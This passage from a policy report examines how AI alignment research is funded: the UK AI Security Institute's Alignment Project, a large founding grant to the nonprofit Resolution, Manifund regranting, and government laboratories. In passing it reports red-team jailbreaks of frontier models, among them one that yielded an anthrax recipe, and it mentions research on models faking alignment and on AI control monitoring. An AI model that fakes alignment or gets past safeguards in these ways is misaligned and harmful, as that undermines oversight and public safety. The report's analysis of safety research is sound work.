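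Reporting lets the funder notice problems early and find out what it paid for. Teams typically have a monthly call with their mentor and write a final report, which the institute checks against the agreed outcomes. If a team can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. The grants are still push funding, because a team that completes an agreed experiment is paid even if the result is disappointing. But a team that realises in its third month that it is asking the wrong question will presumably have to renegotiate its milestones before changing course.

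### What the Alignment Project funded

The 60 projects include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Three that the institute chose to describe take different approaches to the same problem.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information, which economists use to design auctions or contracts that produce a good outcome even when people pursue their own interests. The team will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. It will also study memory. A company can build an AI system that forgets a conversation, an option that economic theory has had little reason to consider because a company can't make an employee forget one.

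At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Training can reach many solutions, and it is hard to predict which one with today's optimisers. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether better prediction helps researchers steer training towards aligned solutions.

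The team will also test whether a related technical change speeds up training and improves performance, which any AI developer would welcome. The project could therefore make models more capable even if it fails as alignment research. This overlap shows why a reviewer would struggle to tell from a proposal alone whether researchers have relabelled capability work as alignment research, though it doesn't mean that this team has.

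The third project comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to be safe by design. One part tracks the source and trustworthiness of information on the web to help the model separate fact from opinion. Another part proposes hypotheses for a separate component to check, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio was on the Alignment Project's advisory board when it launched. Under the rules, the institute was to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but the grant announcement doesn't explain how it handled this one.

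### Other ways to design a call

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, issued a *Request for Proposals* covering 21 research areas. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough. It marked eight areas as favourites, including experiments on whether models pretend to be aligned during training, and tests of systems for monitoring AI. It also warned that proposals in three areas would face a high bar.

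One of the areas marked with a dagger was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Open Philanthropy can't have considered the subject unimportant, because it thought all current approaches might prove insufficient for such systems. It also said its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Marking the areas spared applicants from guessing and probably stopped some from wasting time. But it also discouraged the kind of foundational proposal that other funders may already neglect, as the previous section argued.

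Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words at first and judged applications as they arrived. A funder that reviews applications this way can answer early applicants quickly, but has to accept or reject them without knowing what will come in later. The Alignment Project set a single deadline, which let it compare all the proposals at once but made everyone wait.

UK AISI had already used a two-stage format for a smaller competition, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025. UK AISI's *Grants* asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". None of the Alignment Project's five criteria covers this, although applicants were supposed to use part of their 200-word budget statement to explain why they needed the money.

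Funders can keep the first application form short. For *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a more recent call on AI governance with an October 2026 deadline, Astralis Foundation estimates that applicants who already have a project in mind will need less than an hour to complete the first form.

| Call | Budget | Usual grant | First application | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £15M, later £27M | £50,000–£1M | Up to 1,200 words in three statements | Planned: 8–10 weeks from the deadline; announced after 23 weeks |
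| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40M | $50,000–$5M | 300 words | Planned: 2 weeks for a first reply, then about 2 months from the full proposal |
| UK AISI Challenge Fund | Not given | £50,000–£200,000 | Short form | Planned: 2–4 weeks for a first reply, then up to 4 weeks from the full proposal |
| Astralis Foundation (governance) | About $10M | $100,000–$2M | Under an hour | Planned: 4 weeks for a first reply, 8 weeks in all |

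Funders can also restrict a call to one branch of the field. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and other funders ran a joint call on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks when many AI systems interact. A restricted call makes it easier to find reviewers who know the subject well, and it guarantees that the money reaches that branch, but funders are unlikely to learn from it if they have picked the wrong branch.

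An older model is the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which the agency ran partly with philanthropic money. A philanthropy that gives this way can use an agency's existing reviewers and university links instead of building its own competition, but it will usually have less say over which projects win. The Alignment Project combines public and private money in a similar way.

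### Does an open call reach new people?

The Alignment Project attracted applicants from 466 institutions, including some outside the field's usual ones. A funder relying on personal contacts would have had great difficulty finding applicants at so many. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted applications from 42 countries but grants in only 8. The best proposals could have come from a few countries with strong universities, or reviewers could have preferred familiar institutions. Outsiders can't tell which without the number of applications from each country.

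The rules also favoured established researchers. UK AISI warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of relevant work. Doctoral students could take part but could not lead a project unless the host organisation employed them, and grants didn't cover training. Independent researchers could apply, usually with a host organisation to manage the money. Most of these rules are sensible ways to protect public funds, but together they make the call better at bringing accomplished people into alignment from other disciplines than at finding people with no track record. The researchers in the three projects above are mostly eminent professors, though the institute may have picked well-known names for its announcement.

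Delay is a more serious problem. The institute planned to tell winners between 5 and 19 November 2025 but did not announce the grants until 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the launch, though some winners may have heard earlier. A project designed around the best models of summer 2025 could have been out of date before it started, which matters more for experiments on current systems than for theory. The original timetable was also very ambitious, allowing one week to review all the first applications. Raising another £12 million took time too, but the extra projects it paid for may have been worth the wait.

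### Renewal and the missing second round

Researchers who win a grant still don't know whether they will have funding when it ends. The Alignment Project recommended projects of 6 to 24 months and told teams that additional funding was possible but not guaranteed. Four Canadian projects in the programme each get $165,000 for one year, with the possibility of a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A professor with a permanent post can accept these terms, but they are a weak offer to a young researcher who would have to leave another job or move to another country.

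Regular calls would reduce the uncertainty, because teams could plan to apply again. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the first grants, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026, and it repeated this on its page of research priorities. But by August the website had changed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

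Limited money and the loss of staff may both have contributed to the missing round. According to the website, the first round's awards now total over £27 million, as much as the total the institute announced in February, so another round of that size would have needed new money. The institute also lost some of the people who ran the first round. In June 2026 Irving and other members of its alignment team announced a new nonprofit with researchers from Timaeus, a smaller alignment organisation. They called it Sequent, then renamed it Resolution. They did not link their departure to the missing round in their announcement, but a competition in which staff read 800 applications and mentor 101 teams would be hard to repeat without them.

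Resolution's founders argue against relying on scattered grants. They expect progress to come from combining ideas, such as a theory of how models learn with a method for overseeing them. If separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will have time for very few exchanges. The founders would rather put the researchers in one organisation, and want to raise $100 million to $150 million to start it, roughly three to four times the Alignment Project's fund. They have an interest in persuading funders of this, but have seen more alignment proposals than almost anyone else. They still see a place for small teams, and say they will encourage funders to support them.

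## Large grants that build new research organisations

The Alignment Project paid for projects, such as a two-year study of one training method. Resolution's founders wanted money for an organisation whose leaders would choose the projects themselves. Both are push funding, but a project team has to show that its proposal is good, while the founders of an organisation have to show that they will keep having good ideas and can hire other people who will too.

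### What an organisation can do with the money

An organisation with several years of funding can offer people permanent jobs and hire a strong mathematician before anyone has decided what they will work on. A team with a one-year grant can do neither. Resolution promises pay well above what universities and nonprofits offer, though it won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

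Researchers in one organisation can also share equipment and fixed costs. Five teams that each need 100 computer chips for one week in five can take turns with the same 100. Security is another cost they can share. Resolution expects frontier companies to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods, and to give access only to outsiders with strong security, if to any. If security cost $2 million a year, a team with an Alignment Project grant of £450,000 couldn't pay for it, but an organisation of 60 people would pay about $33,000 per person.

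An organisation funded by a large grant can change direction without a new application. If its research director decides that a question is hopeless, the staff can move to a better one the same week. But the director can also persist with a bad question for a long time, because nobody outside has to approve the next stage.

### The Resolution grant

In the week of 10 July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far (Pirate Wires, 2026). Resolution had hoped for $100 million to $150 million. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's whole technical AI safety team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants, according to the funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

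The grant has a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget that Resolution can pass on to other alignment researchers and to shared services the field relies on. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once its methods have had some success.

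Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch, many of them in Berkeley and others in cities such as London and Melbourne. If 60 staff cost $500,000 a year each, including offices and computing, the base funding would last about three and a half years. By August Resolution had found an office and had nearly 30 staff, according to a job advertisement in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. A handful of research directors, reporting to Geoffrey Irving, will each run a research area, choosing its direction and hiring its staff. Possible areas include game theory, the theory of how models learn, and methods for overseeing very capable systems.

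The founders want people to judge which questions and definitions matter, and are betting that AI systems can do much of the mathematics and experimental work. When they launched, they pointed out that coding agents could already run experiments and that frontier models had recently settled a well-known problem in geometry, the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

The obvious danger is that AI systems will produce many plausible but wrong results. Resolution thinks that combining theory with experiments will help, because researchers can check a claim in two different ways. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 claims, of which 50 are right, and each check passes all the right claims but also one in ten of the wrong ones. After one check, 50 right and 95 wrong claims remain. The second check cuts the wrong claims to about 10, so the share of claims that are right rises from 5 per cent to more than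 80 per cent.

This calculation assumes the two checks make mistakes independently. A badly chosen definition could get past both, and the founders think choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They aren't confident that automation will work in time.

Resolution will run only small and medium-sized experiments, so it depends on companies to use what it finds. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described a good outcome as a proof or small experiment showing that one training method fails where another succeeds. A company could then try the better method on its own systems. Irving also hopes to find obstacles that nobody knows how to overcome, which would be useful to know about even without a solution.

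### What the conditional money protects against

The condition on the $52 million protects Coefficient Giving from paying for staff Resolution never hires and computing it doesn't need. If Resolution stalls at 30 people, Coefficient Giving can presumably keep some of the money and spend it elsewhere. Resolution can still grow without stopping to raise more if hiring goes well.

The condition gives much less protection against research that fails. If Resolution hired 80 capable people, used a lot of computing power and learned almost nothing, it would still have met the kind of condition it has described, and Coefficient Giving would have spent the full $160 million. The condition may also encourage Resolution to hire quickly, even though suitable people are scarce.

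Tying Coefficient Giving's money to research results might have done harm, because researchers whose budget depended on good news would have a reason to play down obstacles. Resolution counts evidence that alignment is hard as a useful finding, and its job advertisement mentions sustaining "a culture of celebrating negative research results". A better condition might be an outside review of how much the research had taught the field, whether the results were positive or negative.

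### How Coefficient Giving sped up its decisions

Under its earlier procedure, Coefficient Giving usually investigated a grant for one to three months, or four to six for complex or multi-year grants. A potential grantee spent around 20 hours on a typical investigation. If the case looked strong, the investigator wrote it up for a manager and senior leaders to approve.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving began requiring active approval from only one person besides the main investigator for a typical grant. It also cut steps that delayed grants, especially those that were clearly good enough. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

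The organisation says that staff time is the main limit on its giving, so getting second opinions from senior colleagues leaves less time for the next grant. Encouraging good grantees to ask for more money also saves time, because the staff already know them. The renewal for Redwood Research, at more than $70 million, is less than half the size of the Resolution grant.

But existing grantees can't fill every gap. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want to see. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in its 2025 letter that creating a new grantee takes far more staff time per dollar at first, but can lead to more capacity and impact later. He was willing to let AI giving grow more slowly in 2026 if that helped it grow in the longer term.

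In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found AI safety organisations. Its staff also approach possible founders directly, use talent scouts, pay a bounty for successful referrals and hold pitch days with other organisations. They are particularly interested in people who work at frontier companies.

Coefficient Giving's Tailwind call offers founders $2 million to $20 million to start an organisation and run it for 18 to 36 months. It also offers $20 million to $200 million or more to new organisations with exceptional founding teams and existing ones with strong records. Coefficient Giving encourages founders to budget for competitive salaries, including their own. The call covers much more than alignment research. Its examples from other industries include accident investigators and independent auditors, so Tailwind could succeed and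 still add few alignment researchers.

### Regranting

A funder short of staff can also use regranting, which means giving a budget to a chosen person or organisation to grant to others. Manifund, a funding platform founded in 2023, has published unusually full records of its regranting. It divides donors' money among experts, each of whom had at least $100,000 to give away in the 2025 programme. The experts choose projects without needing a committee's agreement and publish their reasons. Manifund (2025) says the money can reach the recipient's bank account in less than a week.

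By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. That averages about $15,000 per grant. Grants this small are too much trouble for many large funders, but they can pay someone to find out whether an idea deserves a larger grant.

Manifund's best example is Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Evan Hubinger, a regrantor, had mentored its co-founder Jesse Hoogland and knew the work well. In 2023 Hubinger and three other regrantors gave Hoogland's team $143,200 to test whether a new approach to interpretability was worth pursuing. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) reports that this was the team's first research funding and that Hoogland said it let them start months earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave them $500,000.

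The four grants were less independent than they look. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, two of the other regrantors added money because Hubinger had endorsed the project. Deferring to an expert in this way spreads their knowledge quickly, but any mistake in Hubinger's judgment would have carried over to those two grants.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) values the original $143,000 as though it had bought a stake in a company. By this method, the merger and the $160 million grant made the stake worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date. A single big success can make up for many failures, but this valuation doesn't show that the original grant was one. The $160 million is for research that Resolution has yet to do, so it shows only that another funder was impressed. Richardson, who works for Manifund, also thought Timaeus would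 probably have found its later funding anyway. It is safer to conclude that regranting brought some promising research forward by several months.

Regrantors don't always fund alignment research. In the programme's latest year, they gave $100,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI. The largest recipient, at $365,000, was Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for superintelligence. A donor who wants to pay only for alignment research would need to restrict what regrantors can fund.

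Berger doubts that regranting generally saves much effort, because it may just move grantmaking staff from one payroll to another. Manifund replies that its regrantors are part-timers, and that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Manifund's argument is plausible where regrantors already know the researchers, as Hubinger did, but less so where they would have to investigate strangers. Resolution's staff should know many alignment theorists, so they are well placed to use their own regranting budget. However, they will sometimes have to judge groups that compete with Resolution for staff and money.

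Manifund has found it harder to raise money than to find people to spend it. When it published *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), a follow-up to its 2026 appeal, Manifund still hoped to raise $2 million for the next round, one-eightieth of the Resolution grant.

### Objections to large founding grants

When one funder provides most of the money, its opinions can shape the whole field. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which charity staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars suggests asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the present one left. Few others could do this for Resolution. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that only Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation will direct more than $160 million to AI safety in 2026.

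Berger acknowledges the related danger that a funder comes to believe it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. The Resolution grant seems fairly safe from this, since the founders published their own research plan before they announced the funding. Tailwind carries more risk because the funder helps decide which organisations should exist.

Adding more large funders would help, but it has drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so new foundations might hire them from existing ones. More funders also make it more likely that at least one backs a harmful project. If five funders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of approving it by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Lewars thinks a handful of funders who compare notes can avoid most of this problem, and that a lone funder has nobody to challenge a bad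 decision. Lewars runs a business that advises donors and manages a fund, and discloses the conflict of interest.

Large grants may also get less outside review than small ones. Even the smallest Alignment Project grants had to pass a separate final panel. Coefficient Giving requires one extra approval for typical grants. Its staff may have examined the Resolution grant more closely, but neither organisation's announcement mentions outside reviewers. A funder could reply that the founders' records are already public. Irving helped develop the alignment method that companies now use most, and Tsimerman has a Fields Medal. Their records are good reason to expect good research from them, but weaker evidence that they can run an organisation.

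New organisations also recruit from existing ones. Resolution's first researchers already worked on alignment elsewhere, so its growth to nearly 30 staff added fewer than 30 people to the field. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. It doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, so other organisations will have to train them. The founders hope to compensate by publishing quickly and sharing their software where security allows. The grant could still be worthwhile if the researchers achieve much more together than they did apart, as the founders expect.

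Finally, an organisation is hard to close. A professor can return to other work when a project grant ends, but as many as 80 people could lose their jobs if Coefficient Giving declined to renew its support for Resolution. The funder might therefore be tempted to keep paying for mediocre research. Resolution's structure helps a little, because Irving could close one research area and keep the others.

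A funder could instead build an organisation in steps. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and the programme now takes around 100 fellows at a time. Timaeus also grew from a small grant. Starting small gives a funder several chances to stop, but it takes years, and Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within the next few years. The case for giving them $160 million at the outset therefore depends heavily on whether they are roughly right about how soon it could arrive.

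## Government laboratories

Three of Resolution's seven founders came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, meaning a public body that employs researchers and runs its own experiments. The institute also funds outside research through the Alignment Project and smaller grant schemes. It is not a regulator, so it can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist until 2026, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that some of its work is good because it happens inside the government, and some because the institute is an independent organisation full of talented people. Philanthropies can fund the second kind of work elsewhere, so the case for a government laboratory depends on what being in government adds. This might be access to classified information, standing agreements with frontier companies, steadier support than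 a grant, and findings that belong to the public.

### Money and the October 2026 Budget

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. This is a lot for a public body, but very little compared with what a frontier company spends. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than the institute's budget for a whole year (about $88 million).

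The institute's funding is fairly steady. In June 2025 the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead, gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. At £66 million a year, that would last more than three and a half years, while most Alignment Project grants end within two.

More money followed in the October 2026 Budget, but none of it is specifically for alignment. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute an additional £120 million for research, technical standards and testing AI systems. The Treasury didn't give a period, but if spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent. The announcement's other security measures were £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence.

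The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will deal with some of the consequences of misalignment after they occur. Research on preventing them will compete for a share of the £120 million with the institute's other work, including its work on hacking and weapons.

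### Access to frontier models

Under voluntary agreements, frontier companies let the institute test models before release. Staff try to make a model misbehave, then report what they find so that the company can fix it. Members of the institute's red team, who simulate attacks, got past the safeguards of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

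The agreements worked well in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. The company kept the model from the public because it feared Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

Five months later the agreements looked much weaker. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government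 review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies".

The institute never lost access entirely. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan did not name all the models, and he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

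An interruption of a few weeks inconveniences people who test finished products, but it could ruin a study that tracks how a behaviour changes between versions of a model, because the missed version may never be available again in the same form.

Testers can learn a lot by questioning a finished model, but alignment researchers who want to know why training produced a bad behavior also need to know how the company trained the model. The institute describes its access to companies' "development approaches" as privileged, whereas The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both could be partly right if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details. Irving still thinks that research needing full access to the inside of the best models, or training at full scale, is easiest to do within a company.

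Parliament could give the institute a legal right to see models. In January 2025 the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* noted that the institute still had no statutory power.

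A House of Commons committee has since proposed giving a separate regulator legal powers to demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block releases. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the institute would supply technical evidence while ministers decided what risks were acceptable. Keeping the regulator separate from the institute makes sense for research, since a company will probably show less to a laboratory that can punish it. But a British law would not remove the pressure from Washington, and a company that disliked the terms could release its models later in Britain, or not at all.

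### Classified information and published findings

The clearest advantage of working inside government is access to secrets. Researchers need information that governments rightly keep secret to judge whether a chatbot's instructions would help someone build a weapon. The institute works with Britain's cyber security agency and defence laboratory, and has hired from the intelligence services.

Access to classified information matters much less for alignment, because most alignment questions concern how training works. For example, no intelligence agency has information that explains why a model trained to be honest in one setting lies in another. Classified reports could still help researchers learn about incidents that companies and governments have kept quiet, or understand how an enemy might tamper with a model.

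Clearances also make hiring harder. Britain's middle levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest usually requires ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, and not every job requires vetting. A researcher arriving from California could therefore start alignment work quickly, but might wait years to join a project that uses secret material.

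In principle, taxpayers should get the findings of research they fund. The institute publishes many papers and gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models, but it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. After thousands of automated prompts, one AI system gave the red team a working recipe for anthrax, which nobody should publish. Most alignment research contains nothing so dangerous, so there is less reason to keep it secret.

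The institute may have another reason for discretion, since it depends on companies' goodwill and a company might be slower to share its next model after an embarrassing report. The institute has openly reported serious gaps in every leading model it has tested, and there is no evidence that it has suppressed a finding for this reason, though outsiders can't check what it has left out.

Government laboratories are supposed to answer to MPs, while a philanthropy's grantees would have no such duty, but public ownership evidently doesn't guarantee quick answers. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee requested a meeting with the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond and had then proposed a date when members would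 be away (Byrne, 2026).

### Research on alignment

Alignment and AI control are two of the seven research areas the institute gives as examples of its work. The others include cyberattacks, companies' safeguards against misuse, and the effects of AI on society. Much of the work in these other areas measures what models can do. In one test, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tackled a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. The result is useful for network defense, but it doesn't show how to build a model that would refuse to carry out such an attack.

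Irving says the institute's work changes as risks become more speculative. Companies broadly agree about the danger of people using AI to make biological weapons, and they have defences that the institute can try to break. When the institute began studying AI control, no company had defences in use, so its researchers had to simulate them before attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this general kind, though Irving doesn't say that the institute caused the change.

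Alignment is harder to study this way because people disagree about what an alignment failure would look like. The institute's alignment team focused on theory, especially the theory of oversight, and ran the Alignment Project.

One of the institute's biggest experiments came from its work on human influence, but it also has a lesson for alignment. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. They measured how far the conversations moved people's opinions and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 per cent. The changes that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate.

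This resembles the software example at the start of the report, in which training on a measurable goal damaged something else that people wanted, but it isn't evidence that a model has hidden aims of its own. The experiment shows what a public laboratory can do with enough money and staff, but a university with a large grant could also have run it, since it didn't depend on state secrets.

### Pay and Irving's departure

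The AI Security Institute pays technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a job notice from August 2026. It pays well above normal civil service salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also makes a generous pension contribution of 28.97 per cent, but only on base pay. At the top level, that comes to about £21,600, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full salary.

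These are good salaries by British standards, yet many of the staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some told The New York Times they saw the job as a "tour of duty". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, gave up an early investment in Anthropic, selling the stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026.

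Family reasons, rather than pay, seem to explain Irving's departure, which Irving announced in May 2026 as a move back to the San Francisco area. Irving called the institute a favourite job, planned to stay on as an adviser, and said that bureaucratic friction had fallen as the institute produced results.

The colleagues who also left are better evidence of a problem. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, both from the alignment team, helped found Resolution, and more of the team's researchers joined them. They left to do much the same research elsewhere. Resolution could offer higher pay, a large computing budget and one subject to concentrate on, whereas Irving had been spending about 80 per cent of his advisory time at the institute on matters other than alignment. Resolution says it stays outside the frontier companies because its staff may need to raise the alarm publicly and want to avoid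 being drawn into the same few approaches. These reasons don't explain why the founders left the institute, since a government laboratory is also outside the companies.

The institute may still have helped the field. When Irving left Google DeepMind for government, he thought most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside AI companies, a view he now calls "a bad take". Two years at the institute helped produce the team behind Resolution. But a laboratory that loses people after training them for two years needs projects that others can take over, and the Alignment Project's second call has not appeared.

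A government cannot realistically match company pay, but it could give a few senior researchers a protected budget and freedom from other duties. These cost less and may matter more to people who have already turned down very high pay. It could also let staff move between the institute and outside organisations without giving up their projects.

### Changes of mission

The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

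Kyle (2025) explained the change to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later. The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

People who feared that "security" would displace alignment had some reason to, since every example Kyle gave to explain the new name was about people misusing AI. But near the end of the letter Kyle warned that risks could also come "from the models themselves", and the institute launched the Alignment Project five months later. Alignment work continued under the new name and had more public money by July 2025 than before, though a minister could still have ended it with another letter.

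The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had worked since 2015 on areas such as health and the environment. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure in September 2025 after political pressure to shift towards defence, as Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported. A government laboratory's priorities can change after an election, and its staff depend on a single employer. Philanthropies change their minds too, but a researcher whose funder loses interest can look for another.

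### The American and Canadian institutes

The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own. The new name fits the center's mandate fairly well: it develops voluntary standards, evaluates models for national security risks and acts as industry's main contact in government for testing. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency known for measurement, and alignment research is at most a small part of its work.

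The centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual budget. Yet in September American bodies got to test models that the British institute could not, even though Britain had spent years building the larger laboratory and friendlier relations with the companies. The companies were American, and this affected access more than the quality of the testing did.

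Canada's institute puts much more emphasis on research. The Canadian government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, the research organisation that paid for the four Canadian grants in the Alignment Project, runs a programme for academics on the institute's behalf. The National Research Council, a public laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses. The institute therefore spends part of its small budget on university researchers who already have jobs, laboratories and students. This is cheap and gives the researchers more independence, but it doesn't build a large team with its own access to frontier models.

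### Proposals for larger public laboratories

A government that wants more alignment research could use laboratories it already has. The US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories have supercomputers, secure buildings and staff with clearances. Private contractors and universities run all but one of them, so most of their scientists aren't on civil service pay scales.

Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposes that the White House and the NSF set national priorities to guide basic research at government laboratories, but acknowledges that much of the expertise is now in universities, startups and AI companies. A national laboratory could supply computers and secure buildings, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of alignment researchers as everyone else. Kraprayoon suggests a fellowship for young researchers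 that would include periods at government laboratories, as part of a programme costing around $40 million a year.

The NSF plans instead to fund independent research organisations through a scheme called X-Labs. An alignment laboratory funded this way could set its own salaries and choose its own projects. It would be more like Resolution than the British institute, and like Resolution it would be hard to close, but its money would come from taxpayers.

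Britain is already trying something similar in biosecurity. Its AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent nonprofit with £100 million of government money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly in computing and credits for using their models. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the lab as part of a strategy to build AI institutions outside existing departments.

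The arrangement could solve the pay problem and make it harder for a minister to change the mission, but it would suit alignment less well than biology. A biosecurity laboratory uses AI models as tools, whereas an alignment laboratory has to report on their faults and would get two-thirds of its resources from the companies that made them. The credits are also worth less than their face value to a group that needs to retrain models or examine their weights.

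The most ambitious proposals would create an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN's member states share the cost roughly in proportion to national income, and have built machines that none of them would have paid for alone. A treaty protects CERN from a change of government in any one country.

The analogy is weakest on equipment. Physicists go to CERN because the accelerator is there, but the best AI models belong to companies. If ten countries each contributed as much as Britain now spends on its institute, the laboratory would have £660 million a year, or about $880 million. That would pay for roughly eight days of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure at the rate above. The laboratory could do a lot of theory and many experiments on smaller models, but it could not train systems to rival the frontier companies' models. It would still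 have to ask the companies for access, although they would find it harder to refuse ten governments together than one.

Its members would also have to agree on what to publish. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results generally available. That was sensible for particle physics, but an alignment laboratory might discover a training method that made models both safer and more capable, and some members would want to keep it from their rivals.

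## Government research programmes with a fixed mission

A government that wants a particular technical result can run a mission programme, a time-limited research programme with a defined technical goal and a manager who picks, steers and ends projects. The researchers stay at their own universities and companies, so the government doesn't have to build a laboratory. The US military research agency DARPA made this approach famous and now helps to run AI Forge. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which borrowed much from DARPA, has a programme called Safeguarded AI.

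### The DARPA model

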